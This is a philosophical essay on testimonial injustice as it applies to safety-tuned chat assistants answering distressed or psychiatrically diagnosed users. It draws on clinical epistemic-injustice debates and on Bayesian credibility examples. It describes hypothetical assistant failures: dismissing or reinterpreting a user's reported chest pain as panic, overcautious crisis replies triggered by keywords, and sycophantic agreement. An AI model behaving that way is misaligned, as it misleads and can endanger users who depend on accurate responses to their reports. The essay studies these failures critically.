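# Testimonial injustice in AI assistants' replies to distressed users

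## Testimonial injustice, and what a user's testimony is in a chat

Testimonial injustice is the wrong of giving a speaker less credibility than the evidence warrants because of prejudice about the group they belong to. Miranda Fricker (2007) gave the concept its standard form, and philosophers and clinicians have since applied it to psychiatric and chronically ill patients whose doctors do not believe them. Testimony here means anything one person tells another as true, not just statements in court. A patient gives testimony when they say that it hurts, that it started at four o'clock, or that the last drug made it worse.

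People now tell such things to chat assistants. Many of these assistants are safety-tuned, meaning their developers have trained and configured them to avoid harm. Some users are distressed, meaning they are in pain, ill, frightened or thinking of hurting themselves, with or without a diagnosis. An assistant that dismisses what such a user reports may be repeating an old wrong or showing reasonable caution, and we need some terms to tell the two apart.

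### Fricker's account

Fricker begins with a scene from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Dickie Greenleaf has disappeared, and his fiancée, Marge Sherwood, suspects that Tom Ripley murdered him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, she suspects Ripley because he has the rings that Dickie told her he would never take off. Dickie's father answers, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." Marge is right, and by dismissing her he loses his chance to learn what happened to his son.

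Listeners can't check most of what they hear, so they make a quick credibility judgement about whether the speaker knows the facts and is being honest. Stereotypes help with this, and Fricker does not object to them as such. For example, trusting the family doctor about a rash relies on a fairly reliable stereotype. Her standard is that listeners should give a speaker as much credibility as the evidence that what the speaker says is true supports. Identity prejudice, meaning prejudice for or against people because of some feature of their social identity, distorts this judgement. When it leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than the evidence supports, the speaker suffers a credibility deficit, which is Fricker's central case of testimonial injustice.

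Fricker allows that Greenleaf may mean well, may not notice what he is doing, and is right that Marge is under great strain. This makes his example useful for thinking about chats, where a reply can dismiss a user in a kind tone.

Not every credibility deficit is an injustice, though. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks a man up online, finds him listed under medical sciences, and gives his opinions on moral philosophy less weight than she would give a colleague's. He is a medical ethicist. In Fricker's view, she has misjudged him but not wronged him, because prejudice played no part. This holds even if her search was hopelessly careless. The exemption matters for software because many of the ways an assistant could underrate a user are more like the careless search than the Greenleaf case. Whether a program can be prejudiced is a separate dispute. "Discounting" is the neutral word for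 giving a report less weight, whether for good reasons or bad.

A listener can also give a speaker too much credibility, believing them more than their evidence and reliability warrant. Fricker's example of this credibility excess is a professor who asks a junior colleague to criticise a draft before a conference. The colleague admires her too much to press hard, and so lets her down. The equivalent in chat assistants is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Fricker holds that a single act of excess may do harm but does not insult anyone as a knower, so she reserves the term "testimonial injustice" for deficits, with a possible exception for people whom a lifetime of deference has made foolish. Others disagree, including Emmalon Davis, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites. Davis argues that flattering stereotypes, such as that all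 Asians are good at mathematics, also wrong people by letting them contribute only what the stereotype expects. Whether or not credibility excess counts as testimonial injustice, a frightened user can come to serious harm if an assistant only agrees with their mistaken theory.

Sometimes the trouble lies further back, in the language that speaker and listener share. Hermeneutical injustice is Fricker's name for what happens when a society lacks the concepts for some group's experience, because of structural prejudice in how it came by its concepts. Women suffered sexual harassment at work before anyone had a name for it, and had trouble explaining it even to themselves. Women with postpartum depression, before medicine recognised it, met suspicion from husbands and doctors. Later writers add that a group may have perfectly good words of its own which outsiders never learned. In a chat, a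 gap like this would show up as vagueness. A user who can say only that something feels "wrong" may be reporting it as exactly as the available words allow, and Fricker's advice to a listener who suspects such a gap is to adjust credibility upwards. (Vagueness alone proves nothing. Plenty of pains are hard for anybody to describe.)

### What speakers leave out

The philosopher Kristie Dotson's *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011) describes ways listeners silence members of oppressed groups. One is testimonial quieting, in which a person speaks but the audience fails to recognise them as someone who knows. Another is testimonial smothering, in which the speaker cuts their own testimony down beforehand to what the audience has shown it can handle.

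*Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts* (Warman, 2021) applies Dotson's three conditions for testimonial smothering to women who do not tell doctors about violence at home. First, the testimony must be risky, meaning that a listener could easily misunderstand it and the misunderstanding could do harm. Second, the listener must have shown the speaker that they are not competent to receive it. Third, that incompetence must come, or seem to come, from ignorance rooted in the listener's social position. Many women who do tell a doctor are disbelieved or blamed, and many would prefer the doctor to ask. Warman thinks the second condition is too strict, because a speaker can reasonably expect incompetence from a listener who has not yet shown any.

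The same thing could happen with an assistant. Someone who has mentioned a panic disorder twice and received breathing exercises both times may leave it out the third time. The reply might well improve, but the assistant would be missing a medically useful fact. Someone reading the log of that conversation would see nothing wrong, because the user never typed the smothered testimony.

### One message, five kinds of claim

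Suppose a user writes, "I've had panic disorder for six years. This afternoon I carried the shopping up two flights of stairs and my chest started to hurt. It's a heavy pressure, and it's different from my panic attacks. I don't think this is anxiety. I'm going to lie down and see if it passes."

The message describes a personal history, an event, a sensation, a cause and an intention that bears on risk, so "believe the user" is poor advice unless we know which of these is in question.

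The user has the most authority about the sensation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026), many philosophers hold that there is no gap between how a sensation seems and how it is, so if it feels like pressure, there is a feeling of pressure. Outside checks also rely on what people report, because a brain scan can reveal pain only after researchers have matched scans to what people say they feel. Some philosophers, including Eric Schwitzgebel, trust introspection much less, but they have no better source of evidence about what a person feels.

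That authority covers what a user feels, such as a skipped heartbeat, but not whether the heart actually skipped a beat. *Biobehavioral approach to distinguishing panic symptoms from medical illness* (Tunnell, Corner and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which panic patients tended to report an irregular heartbeat when they had none. In another experiment, however, highly anxious people with a history of panic attacks recognised true feedback about their heart rate as often as calmer people did.

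A user's testimony about events and their own history rests on memory and on having been there. The user knows about the stairs as any witness would, and camera footage could show that they are mistaken. They know their past attacks firsthand, but the diagnosis came from a clinician, and a medical record could confirm or contradict it. An assistant usually has neither footage nor records, so the user's word on these matters deserves weight mainly because it is the only evidence the assistant has.

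"Different from my panic attacks" compares a present sensation with remembered ones. Memory is fallible, so this is a little less reliable than "it's a heavy pressure". But the user has six years of attacks to compare it with, and nobody else felt them. The user is saying only that the pain feels unlike those attacks, but this is easy to mistake for a diagnosis, and an assistant that makes that mistake will doubt the statement for the wrong reason.

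Users have less authority about the causes of what they feel than about the feeling itself. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their own responses. In one study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, people said they preferred a product for its quality when all the products were identical and its position had apparently decided their choice. Wilson later conceded that people do have privileged access when the conscious self causes the response. This research did not cover chest pain, but its conclusion applies even more strongly there, because people cannot observe their coronary arteries through introspection. "I don't think this is anxiety" is therefore an inference. It may be a good one, and it draws on evidence that only the user has, but a listener may weigh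 it like any other inference.

Intentions are different again. Some philosophers argue that people form their intentions by deciding, rather than observing them as they observe an itch. If a user says they are going to lie down, the assistant has no grounds to dispute that this is their plan. But whether lying down is safe is a prediction, and deciding to do it doesn't give the user authority on how it will turn out.

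Whether someone expresses suicidal thoughts does not predict much about whether they will die by suicide. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies covering about 4.7 million people. Roughly 60% of those who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed earlier. In the 29 studies that followed people forward, for about nine years on average, an estimated 1.7% of those who had expressed such thoughts went on to die by suicide. Results varied enormously between studies. These figures don't show that people lie about what they intend, because someone can have suicidal thoughts without intending to act on them, and years can pass between the assessment and the death.

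### Four kinds of reply

A reply can accept, question, reinterpret or ignore a claim, such as the user's statement that this pain is different.

| Reply | Example | What becomes of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | "You know your panic attacks, and this isn't like them. New chest pressure after exertion needs emergency care. Please call now instead of lying down." | The advice rests on it |
| Query | "How long has it lasted, and what feels different about it?" | It stays open, and the user can add to it |
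| Reinterpret | "That sounds like a panic attack. They can feel different each time." | Another account replaces it |
| Ignore | "Let's slow things down. Breathe in for four counts." | It disappears |

The accepting reply takes the user's word for the feeling, leaves the cause open and argues against the plan. Accepting the wrong claim can also be dangerous. Suppose the same user, with the new pressure after the stairs, had written "it's just my panic again". Simply agreeing would be credibility excess about the cause, and Tunnell and colleagues warn that a patient's misinterpretation or denial can critically delay treatment.

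Questions are useful when the answers could change the advice. Tunnell and colleagues doubt that doctors can sort symptoms into "typical" panic and "typical" illness, and suggest looking at how often a symptom comes, how long it lasts and what preceded it. Panic attacks peak within minutes, so "How long has it lasted?" is a good question. An assistant that asks "Are you sure it isn't just anxiety?" is reinterpreting the user's report rather than seeking information. When a heart attack is possible, even good questions should not delay the advice to get help.

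An assistant is sometimes right to reinterpret a user's account. According to Tunnell and colleagues, 20 to 35% of people who arrive at emergency departments with chest pain meet the criteria for panic disorder. Emergency staff often miss it, as *Derivation of an updated brief multivariable prediction model to detect panic-related anxiety* notes, and many of these patients go home with their anxiety untreated. An assistant that could never raise the possibility of panic would fail them. The reply in the table's example goes wrong because the user has already given a reason to doubt the panic explanation, and the reply answers it only with a generality. A worse reply would blame stress at work, which the user never mentioned. That would be an unsupported attribution, meaning an explanation of the distress that nothing in the user's account supports.

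A reply that ignores the user's testimony is the easiest to miss because it doesn't contradict anything the user said. A reply can also include an emergency number and still discount the user's account by telling them that what they describe is panic.

### Where a reply comes from

Developers first train a language model to continue text, using a vast collection that includes medical writing and ordinary people's posts. They then train it on conversations. People or other models score candidate replies, and the training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. A company that builds a product on the model usually adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. Many products also run classifiers, separate programs that score messages or draft replies for content such as self-harm. A high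 score can block a reply, add a helpline number or pass the conversation to a more cautious model.

The breathing exercise could have any of three causes. Training may have led the model to associate the word "panic" with calming techniques, the system prompt may have instructed it to act as a wellness coach and avoid medical topics, or a classifier may have replaced its reply with a stock response. The user sees the same words in each case, but each cause would need a different fix.

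### How discounting could arise

An assistant could disbelieve psychiatric patients without anyone having written an instruction to do so. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that whole groups can suffer credibility deficits from causes that are each innocent on their own. Five such causes are plausible in an assistant, but all are hypotheses, and they predict different things.

Developers may penalise under-reaction far more than over-reaction. If they count a missed emergency as 99 times worse than a needless alarm, the policy with the lowest expected penalty is to raise the alarm whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds 1%. Even an honest "I'm not in danger" will seldom bring the estimate down that far. But these penalties explain only why an assistant would discount reassuring testimony. They should make it quicker to send the user with chest pain to hospital, so they cannot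 explain the reply that attributes the pain to panic, unless they cover missed suicide risk but not missed heart attacks.

A classifier may react more to the words in a message than to what the user means by them. For example, it may flag "I'm not suicidal, I'm having chest pain" because it contains the word "suicidal", even though the user is denying being suicidal. Better classifiers take account of context, so each product needs to be tested for this problem. An easy test is to reword a message without changing its meaning and see whether the reply changes.

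A model may learn attitudes as well as facts from clinical writing. The abstract of Tunnell and colleagues' review states that "individuals with panic disorder overutilize personal and healthcare resources". This is a claim about a group, and the review also warns against missing illness. But a model trained on thousands of similar sentences could come to associate the diagnosis with needless worry, and that association would then affect its replies to people who have good reason to worry. In *Understanding epistemic injustice among individuals with psychotic experiences*, Lavalle, Russell and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme human form of this, in which listeners regard people with psychosis as unreliable about everything, even matters unrelated to their delusions. They also caution against treating all such distrust as injustice, since psychosis can impair a person's grip on reality.

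Accurate statistics can also do harm if a reply relies only on the average. In an invented example, 960 of 1,000 episodes of chest pain in people with panic disorder are panic and 40 are something else. Suppose 5% of the panic episodes (48) and 60% of the others (24) feel different from the person's usual attacks. Then one in three of the 72 episodes that feel different is not panic, compared with one in 25 of all episodes. An assistant that answers using the one-in-25 figure has the base rate right but ignores the user's report that this episode feels different, the one piece of evidence that distinguishes their case from the average.

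The last candidate is training meant to reduce the opposite fault, sycophancy. Developers can train a model to stop endorsing whatever users assert, but if that training does not separate theories from first-person reports, the model may learn to push back on both. It would then treat "it's different from my panic attacks" the same way as "my neighbour is poisoning my water". Comparing a model before and after such training would test this. Pushback on users' theories about causes ought to rise, since that is the aim, but a matching rise for plain reports of sensation would mean that the training had taught the model to doubt users about what they know best.

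## When doubting a distressed person is unjust, and whether software can do it

A model that has learned to doubt users about their own sensations gives them less credibility than they deserve, but that alone does not make the doubt unjust. Doctors doubt patients every day, often with good reason. Philosophers and psychiatrists have argued for more than a decade about when such doubt is unjust, and much of what they say applies to chat assistants. It is a separate question whether a program can commit an injustice.

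### The argument from illness

The debate in healthcare opened with *Epistemic injustice in healthcare* (Carel and Kidd, 2014), which describes a doctor stitching a woman who had just given birth. She said that it really hurt, and nobody responded. She said so again and asked whether he was using anaesthetic. He calmly replied that there was no need, because he was nearly finished. Carel, a philosopher who was shadowing another doctor, saw this, and she and Kidd conclude that the doctor dismissed what the woman said about her pain.

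One scene proves little, so Kidd and Carel (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, make a general argument about people with chronic bodily illnesses. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Common stereotypes portray ill people as confused, too emotional to think straight, or so absorbed in their illness that they misreport it.
2. Anyone who really had these traits would be a less reliable witness.
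3. Health professionals, who are short of time and work from standard protocols, often fall back on the stereotypes instead of judging how reliable the particular patient is.
4. Many ill people are more reliable than the stereotypes suggest.
5. Ill people therefore often get less credibility than they deserve, because of prejudice about the ill.

Kidd and Carel accept that some brain injuries, dementia and psychosis impair a person's reliability, and that doctors often understand a treatment better than the patient does. They object to concluding that a patient who knows less about a drug is a poor witness in general. The stereotype that ill people are unreliable can persist even when a patient gives a clear account, because staff may decide they just caught the patient on a good day.

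A doctor can also believe what a patient says and still exclude them from the discussion. Kidd and Carel use the philosopher Christopher Hookway's term "participatory prejudice" for wrongly judging that someone lacks a sense of what is relevant. For instance, a patient may care intensely about incontinence, while the doctor accepts that it happens but treats it as irrelevant.

Doctors can also believe patients too readily. Carel and Kidd compare chronic fatigue syndrome with Munchausen syndrome, in which people fake or cause their own symptoms. Many doctors have dismissed patients with chronic fatigue syndrome or attributed their pain to a psychiatric illness. But doctors usually believe patients with Munchausen syndrome until repeated visits or contradictory findings reveal the deception. Telling doctors to believe patients more would help the first group but make things worse with the second.

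### Psychiatric patients, and the case for doubt

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which becomes both more plausible and more contested when the illness is psychiatric. Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017), in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, argue that people with mental disorders are even more exposed to epistemic injustice than people with bodily illnesses. Mental disorders often bring poverty, isolation and interrupted schooling, and other people tend to blame patients for these. Medical training also teaches doctors to trust scans and blood tests over what patients say, although psychiatry has almost no such tests. The stereotypes are also harsher, and some attach to particular diagnoses. For example, people assume that dementia destroys every mental ability, but patients with mild or moderate dementia can be much better informants than others expect.

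Crichton and colleagues want doctors to accept what psychiatric patients say about their own beliefs and desires unless there is good reason not to. Most of the disagreement is about how often there is good reason.

Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023), in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist*, think that psychiatrists often have good reason to doubt what a patient says. They accept that psychiatrists sometimes treat patients unjustly, but they don't think this criticism should change psychiatric practice. They point out that a patient's race or gender is irrelevant to whether a doctor should trust her, while a diagnosis can be relevant because some mental disorders affect what a person notices, remembers or believes.

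Kious and colleagues describe a depressed, suicidal patient in an emergency room who denies any recent suicide attempt. His blood contains a nearly toxic level of acetaminophen (paracetamol), and marks around his neck suggest a hanging attempt. They would doubt him and look for other explanations of the marks, and they fear that advocates of epistemic justice would tell them to take him at his word. But the rule that Crichton and colleagues propose makes an exception when there are good reasons for doubt, and a blood test is a very good reason, so the two sides need not disagree about this patient.

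They disagree more seriously about how common the injustice is. Kious and colleagues complain that the critics generalise from a handful of cases. Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025), in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, could not find any empirical study that measured how common epistemic injustice is in medicine. They note that later papers often support the claim that it is common by citing earlier papers that had only suggested it. They also offer an innocent explanation of the delivery-room scene. If the doctor had one stitch left, an anaesthetic would have meant at least two more pinpricks, so he may have heard the woman but failed to explain himself.

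In the newest reply, *A reply to "Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare"* (2026), Byrne, Carel and colleagues concede that few systematic studies exist. They answer that a doctor can have a respectable reason in mind and still be acting on a prejudice he is unaware of, such as the belief that women exaggerate pain after childbirth. That's possible, but so is the innocent explanation, and the published accounts don't show that anyone asked the doctor. The scene illustrates the concept well but is poor evidence that the injustice is common. Byrne and colleagues offer stronger evidence when they cite research on stigma, which has found that many doctors are prejudiced against people with certain illnesses.

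The two sides also disagree about remarks that seem irrelevant. A doctor told Carel and Kidd that patients say things like "when I eat lettuce my elbow hurts", and that he has to listen for the important parts. Nielsen and colleagues agree with him. Byrne and colleagues reply that leafy vegetables contain a lot of nickel, which can cause joint pain in people with systemic nickel allergy. A doctor's sense of what is relevant can only be as good as current medical knowledge, and Byrne and colleagues argue that sexism has held back research on conditions that mostly affect women. The lettuce example still doesn't show that doctors should investigate every remark.

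Kious and colleagues also argue that standards of good practice already cover the worst cases. In one of Crichton's examples, doctors detained a former nun after she burned incense at home to drive away evil spirits. A tribunal found no evidence of psychosis and ended the detention. Kious and colleagues call this simply bad practice, since a skilled clinician can tell unusual religious belief from psychosis. They may be right, but a standard that forbids an error does not explain why the error may happen more to some people than to others. Aftab (2023), a psychiatrist, replies in *Epistemic justice is an essential component of good psychiatric care* that, for all anyone knows, the injustice may be more common than his profession imagines. The lack of evidence weakens claims that the injustice is rare as well as claims that it is common.

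A case is more telling when it compares how the same person was treated before and during distress. *The value of doing philosophy in mental health contexts* recounts the experience of Richard Lakeman, a mental health professional who went through a period of mental distress. He reports that when he described his reactions to a psychiatric drug, his colleagues took him less seriously than before. He presumably still had his expertise, but he may have been less reliable while unwell, and this is only his account.

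### Delusions

Delusions complicate the case for believing patients more. Psychiatrists usually identify a delusion as a belief that is false, held with conviction, immune to correction and out of keeping with the person's culture. Sanati and Kyratsous (2015), in *Epistemic injustice in assessment of delusions*, note that critics have attacked all of these criteria. They don't deny that delusions exist, but they worry that once a patient is labelled delusional, doctors may see true beliefs as delusional too, or treat the delusions as meaningless and stop asking about them.

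Kious and colleagues discuss two patients described by Sanati and Kyratsous. A young woman with psychosis feared that her partner was about to leave her, and her doctors mistook her fear for a delusion. A young man threatened someone he said had abused a relative. His doctors thought he was delusional, but the abuse had happened.

Kious and colleagues find the first mistake understandable because the woman did have psychosis and her claim, though true, was improbable beforehand. The first reason is fair, but the second is hard to accept, since partners leave people all the time. Elsewhere, Kious and colleagues invent a patient who says he is Elon Musk's adult son, which would be improbable coming from anyone. The woman's fear would have sounded ordinary coming from someone without a diagnosis, which suggests that it seemed improbable only because of hers.

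Other philosophers have argued that delusions can be meaningful, for example as a response to bullying or abuse, and that dismissing them without engaging with them is unjust. Kious and colleagues reply that a meaningful belief may still be false, and they are right. Knowing why someone believes that the neighbours are poisoning the water does not make the poisoning more likely. Still, asking about the belief may turn up something true. Kious and colleagues think most psychiatrists explore and validate the feelings around a delusion without agreeing outright. Validation here means telling a person that their experience is real and understandable, without necessarily accepting their explanation of it.

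Crichton saw a harder example as a medical student in Munich. A young man on an acute ward said that he was related to the Soviet leader of the day. The consultant took this for a grandiose delusion and therefore as evidence of psychosis, but the man's claim turned out to be true. It was reasonable to doubt him at first. The consultant went wrong by treating that doubt as a diagnostic finding without checking the claim.

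Kious and colleagues say that psychiatry guards against this because doctors interview a patient several times, telephone relatives and read old records, and revise their belief in a claim as they learn more. That is a good defence of a well-run hospital ward, but a chat assistant usually has only one conversation and nobody to telephone. If it believes a user too little or too much at first, it is therefore less likely to correct the mistake.

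The rule for users with delusions shouldn't apply to everyone else, though. Mad in America's *Epistemic Injustice in Clinical Mental Health Encounters* summarises a journal article that criticises this literature for fixating on people in the middle of delusional episodes. A user with panic disorder who reports a new kind of chest pain, for example, has given no sign of being out of touch with reality.

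### How much belief a report deserves

Kious and colleagues describe believing a patient as assigning a probability to a claim and revising it over time. There is a standard rule for such revisions:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the report**

The prior odds are the odds that something is true before the listener considers the report. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely people are to make this report if the thing is true than if it is false. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, the odds the listener should accept after hearing the report.

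The user whose chest began to hurt on the stairs wrote that the pain felt different from their panic attacks. The numbers here are invented, and more cautious than those in the earlier example of 1,000 episodes. If 2% of such episodes are dangerous, the prior odds are 2 to 98. If people say "this is different" in 60% of dangerous episodes and 20% of harmless ones, the likelihood ratio is 3. The posterior odds are then 6 to 98, so the probability of danger is about 5.8%.

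Suppose urgent care is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 4%, which means counting a missed emergency as 24 times worse than a wasted trip. The user should then go, but a listener who gives the report half its proper weight would conclude that the trip isn't worthwhile.

| How the listener treats the user | Prior | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger | Urgent care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
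| Gives the report its full weight | 2% | 3 | 5.8% | Yes |
| Halves the weight of the report | 2% | 1.5 | 3.0% | No |
| Ignores the report | 2% | 1 | 2.0% | No |
| Halves the prior | 1% | 3 | 2.9% | No |

The listener in the second row hasn't called the user a liar, and may even say that they take the report seriously, but doubts it enough that the user stays at home.

A diagnosis can justify changing the initial estimate of how likely an episode is to be dangerous. Two people might each have one dangerous episode of chest pain in their lives. One also has nine harmless episodes, while the other has panic disorder and 49 harmless ones. Any given episode then has a 10% chance of being dangerous for the first person and a 2% chance for the second. A listener who starts from a lower estimate for the person with panic disorder is using evidence, not prejudice. But that person has just as many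 dangerous episodes, so it is very important to notice when an episode is unlike the others.

A diagnosis can also justify changing the likelihood ratio. If research showed that people with panic disorder say "this is different" in 40% of their harmless episodes, the ratio would be 1.5, and the second row of the table would be correct. A fair listener and a prejudiced one can therefore arrive at the same number. The prejudiced listener lowers the prior or the ratio without evidence, because "people like that always say so". A subtler mistake is to lower the prior because of the diagnosis and then lower the ratio for the same reason, which counts one fact twice.

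A diagnosis can be relevant to some symptoms and not others. Sakakibara (2023), in *Epistemic injustice in the therapeutic relationship in psychiatry*, recounts how Elyn Saks went to an emergency room with an unusual and severe headache. Because she had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, the doctor did not examine her properly and missed bleeding around her brain. Panic attacks often cause chest pain, so panic disorder is relevant to judging how likely chest pain is to be dangerous. It is much harder to see how schizophrenia could explain a sudden severe headache.

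Byrne and colleagues mention a questionnaire that asks clinicians whether they would attribute a physical symptom, such as chest pain, to a patient's mental illness. They suggest that strong agreement would at least indicate a risk of testimonial injustice. In the formula's terms, a clinician who strongly agrees has settled on an answer before hearing the report.

Evidence can also make a possibility more likely without justifying disbelief in someone who denies it. According to figures that Crichton and colleagues quote, 8% of people with schizophrenia commit a violent act in a given year, compared with 2% of the general population. A listener may take this fourfold difference into account. But 92% of people with schizophrenia commit no violent act that year, so the diagnosis alone is a poor reason to disbelieve a patient who says she has no violent thoughts.

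A listener can also use the same formula to avoid believing too much. Someone with a persecutory delusion may be completely certain that a stranger is following them, and so may someone who really is being followed. Certainty therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change a listener's belief. Something an outsider could check, such as photographs of the same car on three different days, would be stronger evidence.

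Nobody has reliable values for these ratios in chats. Even with them, the formula would show only whether a listener believed a speaker too little, not whether prejudice was the cause. An assistant might doubt someone too much because of a careless error, which Fricker would not call an injustice.

### Acting without disbelieving

The user with chest pain has only a 5.8% chance of being in danger, but urgent care is still the right advice. A listener can think a danger is unlikely and still act on it, because a missed emergency does much more harm than an unnecessary trip. This matters most when the user says there is no danger. If someone writes that they feel hopeless but are not going to kill themselves, an assistant can believe them and still ask a follow-up question, just as people who trust their own driving wear seatbelts.

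The more harm a step could do, the more likely the danger must be to justify it. A question takes a few seconds, so a small chance of danger is enough. Sending the police to someone's home against their wishes could be frightening and humiliating, and would need much stronger evidence. Small steps can also do harm when they are repeated. Crichton and colleagues note that experienced psychiatric patients become reluctant to disclose psychotic symptoms, because disclosure can lead to detention and forced medication. A user who gets a crisis message every time they mention feeling low may likewise stop mentioning it.

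Crichton's third case shows the difference between protecting someone and disbelieving them. A young man spent about an hour near the edge of a cliff before passers-by rang the police. He agreed to go into hospital and stay there voluntarily, but the staff did not believe he would stay and detained him under the Mental Health Act. His community nurse later told a tribunal that he had gone to the same cliff many times and had been a voluntary patient several times. The hospital's own notes recorded this, and the tribunal ended the detention.

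Kious and colleagues defend the staff, saying that doctors may reasonably err towards preventing suicide when a patient seems at high risk. But their summary omits that the man had agreed to be in hospital. Admitting him was a sensible precaution, and only the compulsion required staff to disbelieve him. The evidence in the notes supported him. Kious and colleagues are right that staff must decide quickly, and the nurse herself conceded that there would always be some risk of self-harm.

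The delivery-room scene may be the reverse, a case of belief without action. If Nielsen and colleagues have guessed right, the doctor believed the woman but had a good reason not to give her an anaesthetic. In that case, he owed her an explanation. An assistant that recommends urgent care, or advises against it, can also explain why, so that the user can see how it interpreted their report and correct any mistakes.

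### Whether a program can commit the wrong

On a strict reading of Fricker, only a person can commit testimonial injustice. Nielsen and colleagues insist that it requires a credibility deficit caused by the hearer's identity prejudice. Fricker connects such prejudice with an "ethically bad affective investment", roughly an emotional stake that makes the hearer resist evidence against the stereotype. There is little reason to think that a chat assistant has an emotional stake in thinking badly of psychiatric patients. On this account, any injustice is committed by the people who wrote the assistant's training text or scored its replies, and the assistant at most passes on their prejudices.

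This conclusion doesn't help the user much. If an assistant gives people with a diagnosis less credibility than the evidence warrants, they get the same bad advice as they would from a prejudiced doctor. Some signs of prejudice can also be seen in behaviour. Without deciding what an assistant feels, anyone can test whether it doubts people because of a group label and whether it keeps doubting them despite contrary evidence.

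Structural accounts place the fault in arrangements rather than in anyone's mind. Byrne and colleagues suggest that a prejudice could be built into a medical procedure. For example, a standard stitching procedure might include ignoring cries of pain because someone once thought that women exaggerate after childbirth. A doctor who followed it could dismiss a patient without holding the prejudice. Byrne and colleagues admit it is unclear whether this would count as testimonial injustice on Fricker's original account. A system prompt instructing an assistant to treat all physical complaints from anxious users as anxiety would be a procedure of this kind.

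Sakakibara adds that a professional's role can create the problem even when the professional means well. Professionals have to sort what clients tell them into categories they know how to handle, and they learn to ignore the rest. Psychiatrists must also sometimes treat what a patient says as a symptom. An assistant configured as a wellness coach has a narrower role than a psychiatrist, so it may classify chest pain as stress, the only category it has instructions for. Sakakibara does not think all such sorting is unjust, and clients often come to a professional because they want someone to examine their ideas critically.

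Pozzi and De Proost (2025), in *Keeping an AI on the mental health of vulnerable populations*, examine Karim, a chatbot that the start-up X2AI launched in 2016 to chat in Arabic with Syrian refugees in Lebanon. The company tested it on only 60 people, mostly men and boys. Karim was a version of Tess, an American chatbot that supplemented human therapy, but refugees used Karim without supervision by trained professionals. Pozzi and De Proost argue that Karim brought Western assumptions about therapy to people with different experiences and left them little room to contribute. Therapy involves forming hypotheses about oneself and questioning them, and a system that mainly gives out information can't support this. Pozzi and De Proost call the result participatory injustice, which can occur even when the chatbot doesn't disbelieve anyone.

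Pozzi and De Proost make a philosophical argument and don't show that Karim's users felt shut out. Current assistants are also far better at open conversation, so we can infer little about them from Karim's technical limits. But a fluent assistant can still exclude a user. Suppose the user with chest pain asks, "Could it be the new tablets I started on Monday?" An assistant that answers "It's natural to look for explanations when we're anxious" treats a possibly useful hypothesis as a symptom of anxiety.

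Something similar could happen with digital phenotyping, which means inferring a person's mental state from data such as phone use, movement and heart rate. Slack and Barclay (2023), in *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, worry that when the data suggest someone is depressed and the person denies it, the denial will count for too little. They worry about this because researchers often describe the data as objective and clinicians often treat a patient's disagreement as part of the illness. They do not claim that the person is always right.

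The odds formula shows how often an alarm can be wrong. Slack and Barclay describe a study by Philip Henson and colleagues that used smartphone data from 63 people with schizophrenia to predict relapse. The method flagged 89% of relapses (its sensitivity) and raised a false alarm in 25% of the cases without a relapse (a specificity of 75%). Dividing 89 by 25 gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.6. If the chance of a relapse was 10% beforehand (an invented figure), an alarm raises it to about 28%, so most alarms would be false. The person might know why an alarm was false, for example because they had broken a leg or left the phone on a table.

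Their denial has a likelihood ratio too. If people who are relapsing say "I'm fine" half as often as people who are not, the denial lowers the probability of relapse from 28% to about 17%. Ignoring the denial leaves the estimate at 28%, and treating it as a symptom raises the estimate further, which can be illogical as well as rude. If "yes, I'm getting ill" would raise the probability of relapse, and the only other possible answer is "no", then "no" must lower it. A listener who takes both answers as signs of illness learns nothing from asking. The same reasoning applies when a classifier flags a message for self-harm and the user explains that they were quoting a song.

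Whether to call any of this testimonial injustice depends on the account one accepts. On Fricker's strict account, an assistant probably can't commit it. On structural accounts, people can commit it through an assistant, and the responsibility lies with the developers and companies who chose the training and instructions and could have checked the results. The structural view fits the case better because it places responsibility on people who can fix the problem. Under this view, however, every software fault might count as an injustice. One can avoid that by keeping Fricker's link to social groups and reserving the term for credibility deficits that follow a group label and are not supported by the evidence.

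Wide deployment also makes the problem worse. Nielsen and colleagues note that Fricker was most concerned with prejudices that follow a person through many parts of life. A doctor's prejudice usually stays in one clinic, but one model may run inside a health app, a school tutor and an employer's helpdesk. If it has learned to associate a diagnosis with unreliability, that association could affect its replies in all three.

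### Replies suited to somebody else

An assistant can also endanger a psychiatric patient by treating them like everyone else. In *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) note that language models produce replies that are statistically typical given their training. These replies usually suit typical users, but a psychiatric patient may understand them differently from most people. "Do everyone a favour, please" is normally a mild request, but someone prone to paranoia could read it as an invitation to suicide.

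Their main example is a hypothetical patient with undertreated paranoid schizophrenia who writes, "The cartel is after me. What should I do?" For most people who say this, sensible advice would be to contact the police or go into hiding. For this patient, the same advice could confirm the delusion and make it harder to shift. The patient may well like the reply, which makes the problem hard to detect from user ratings.

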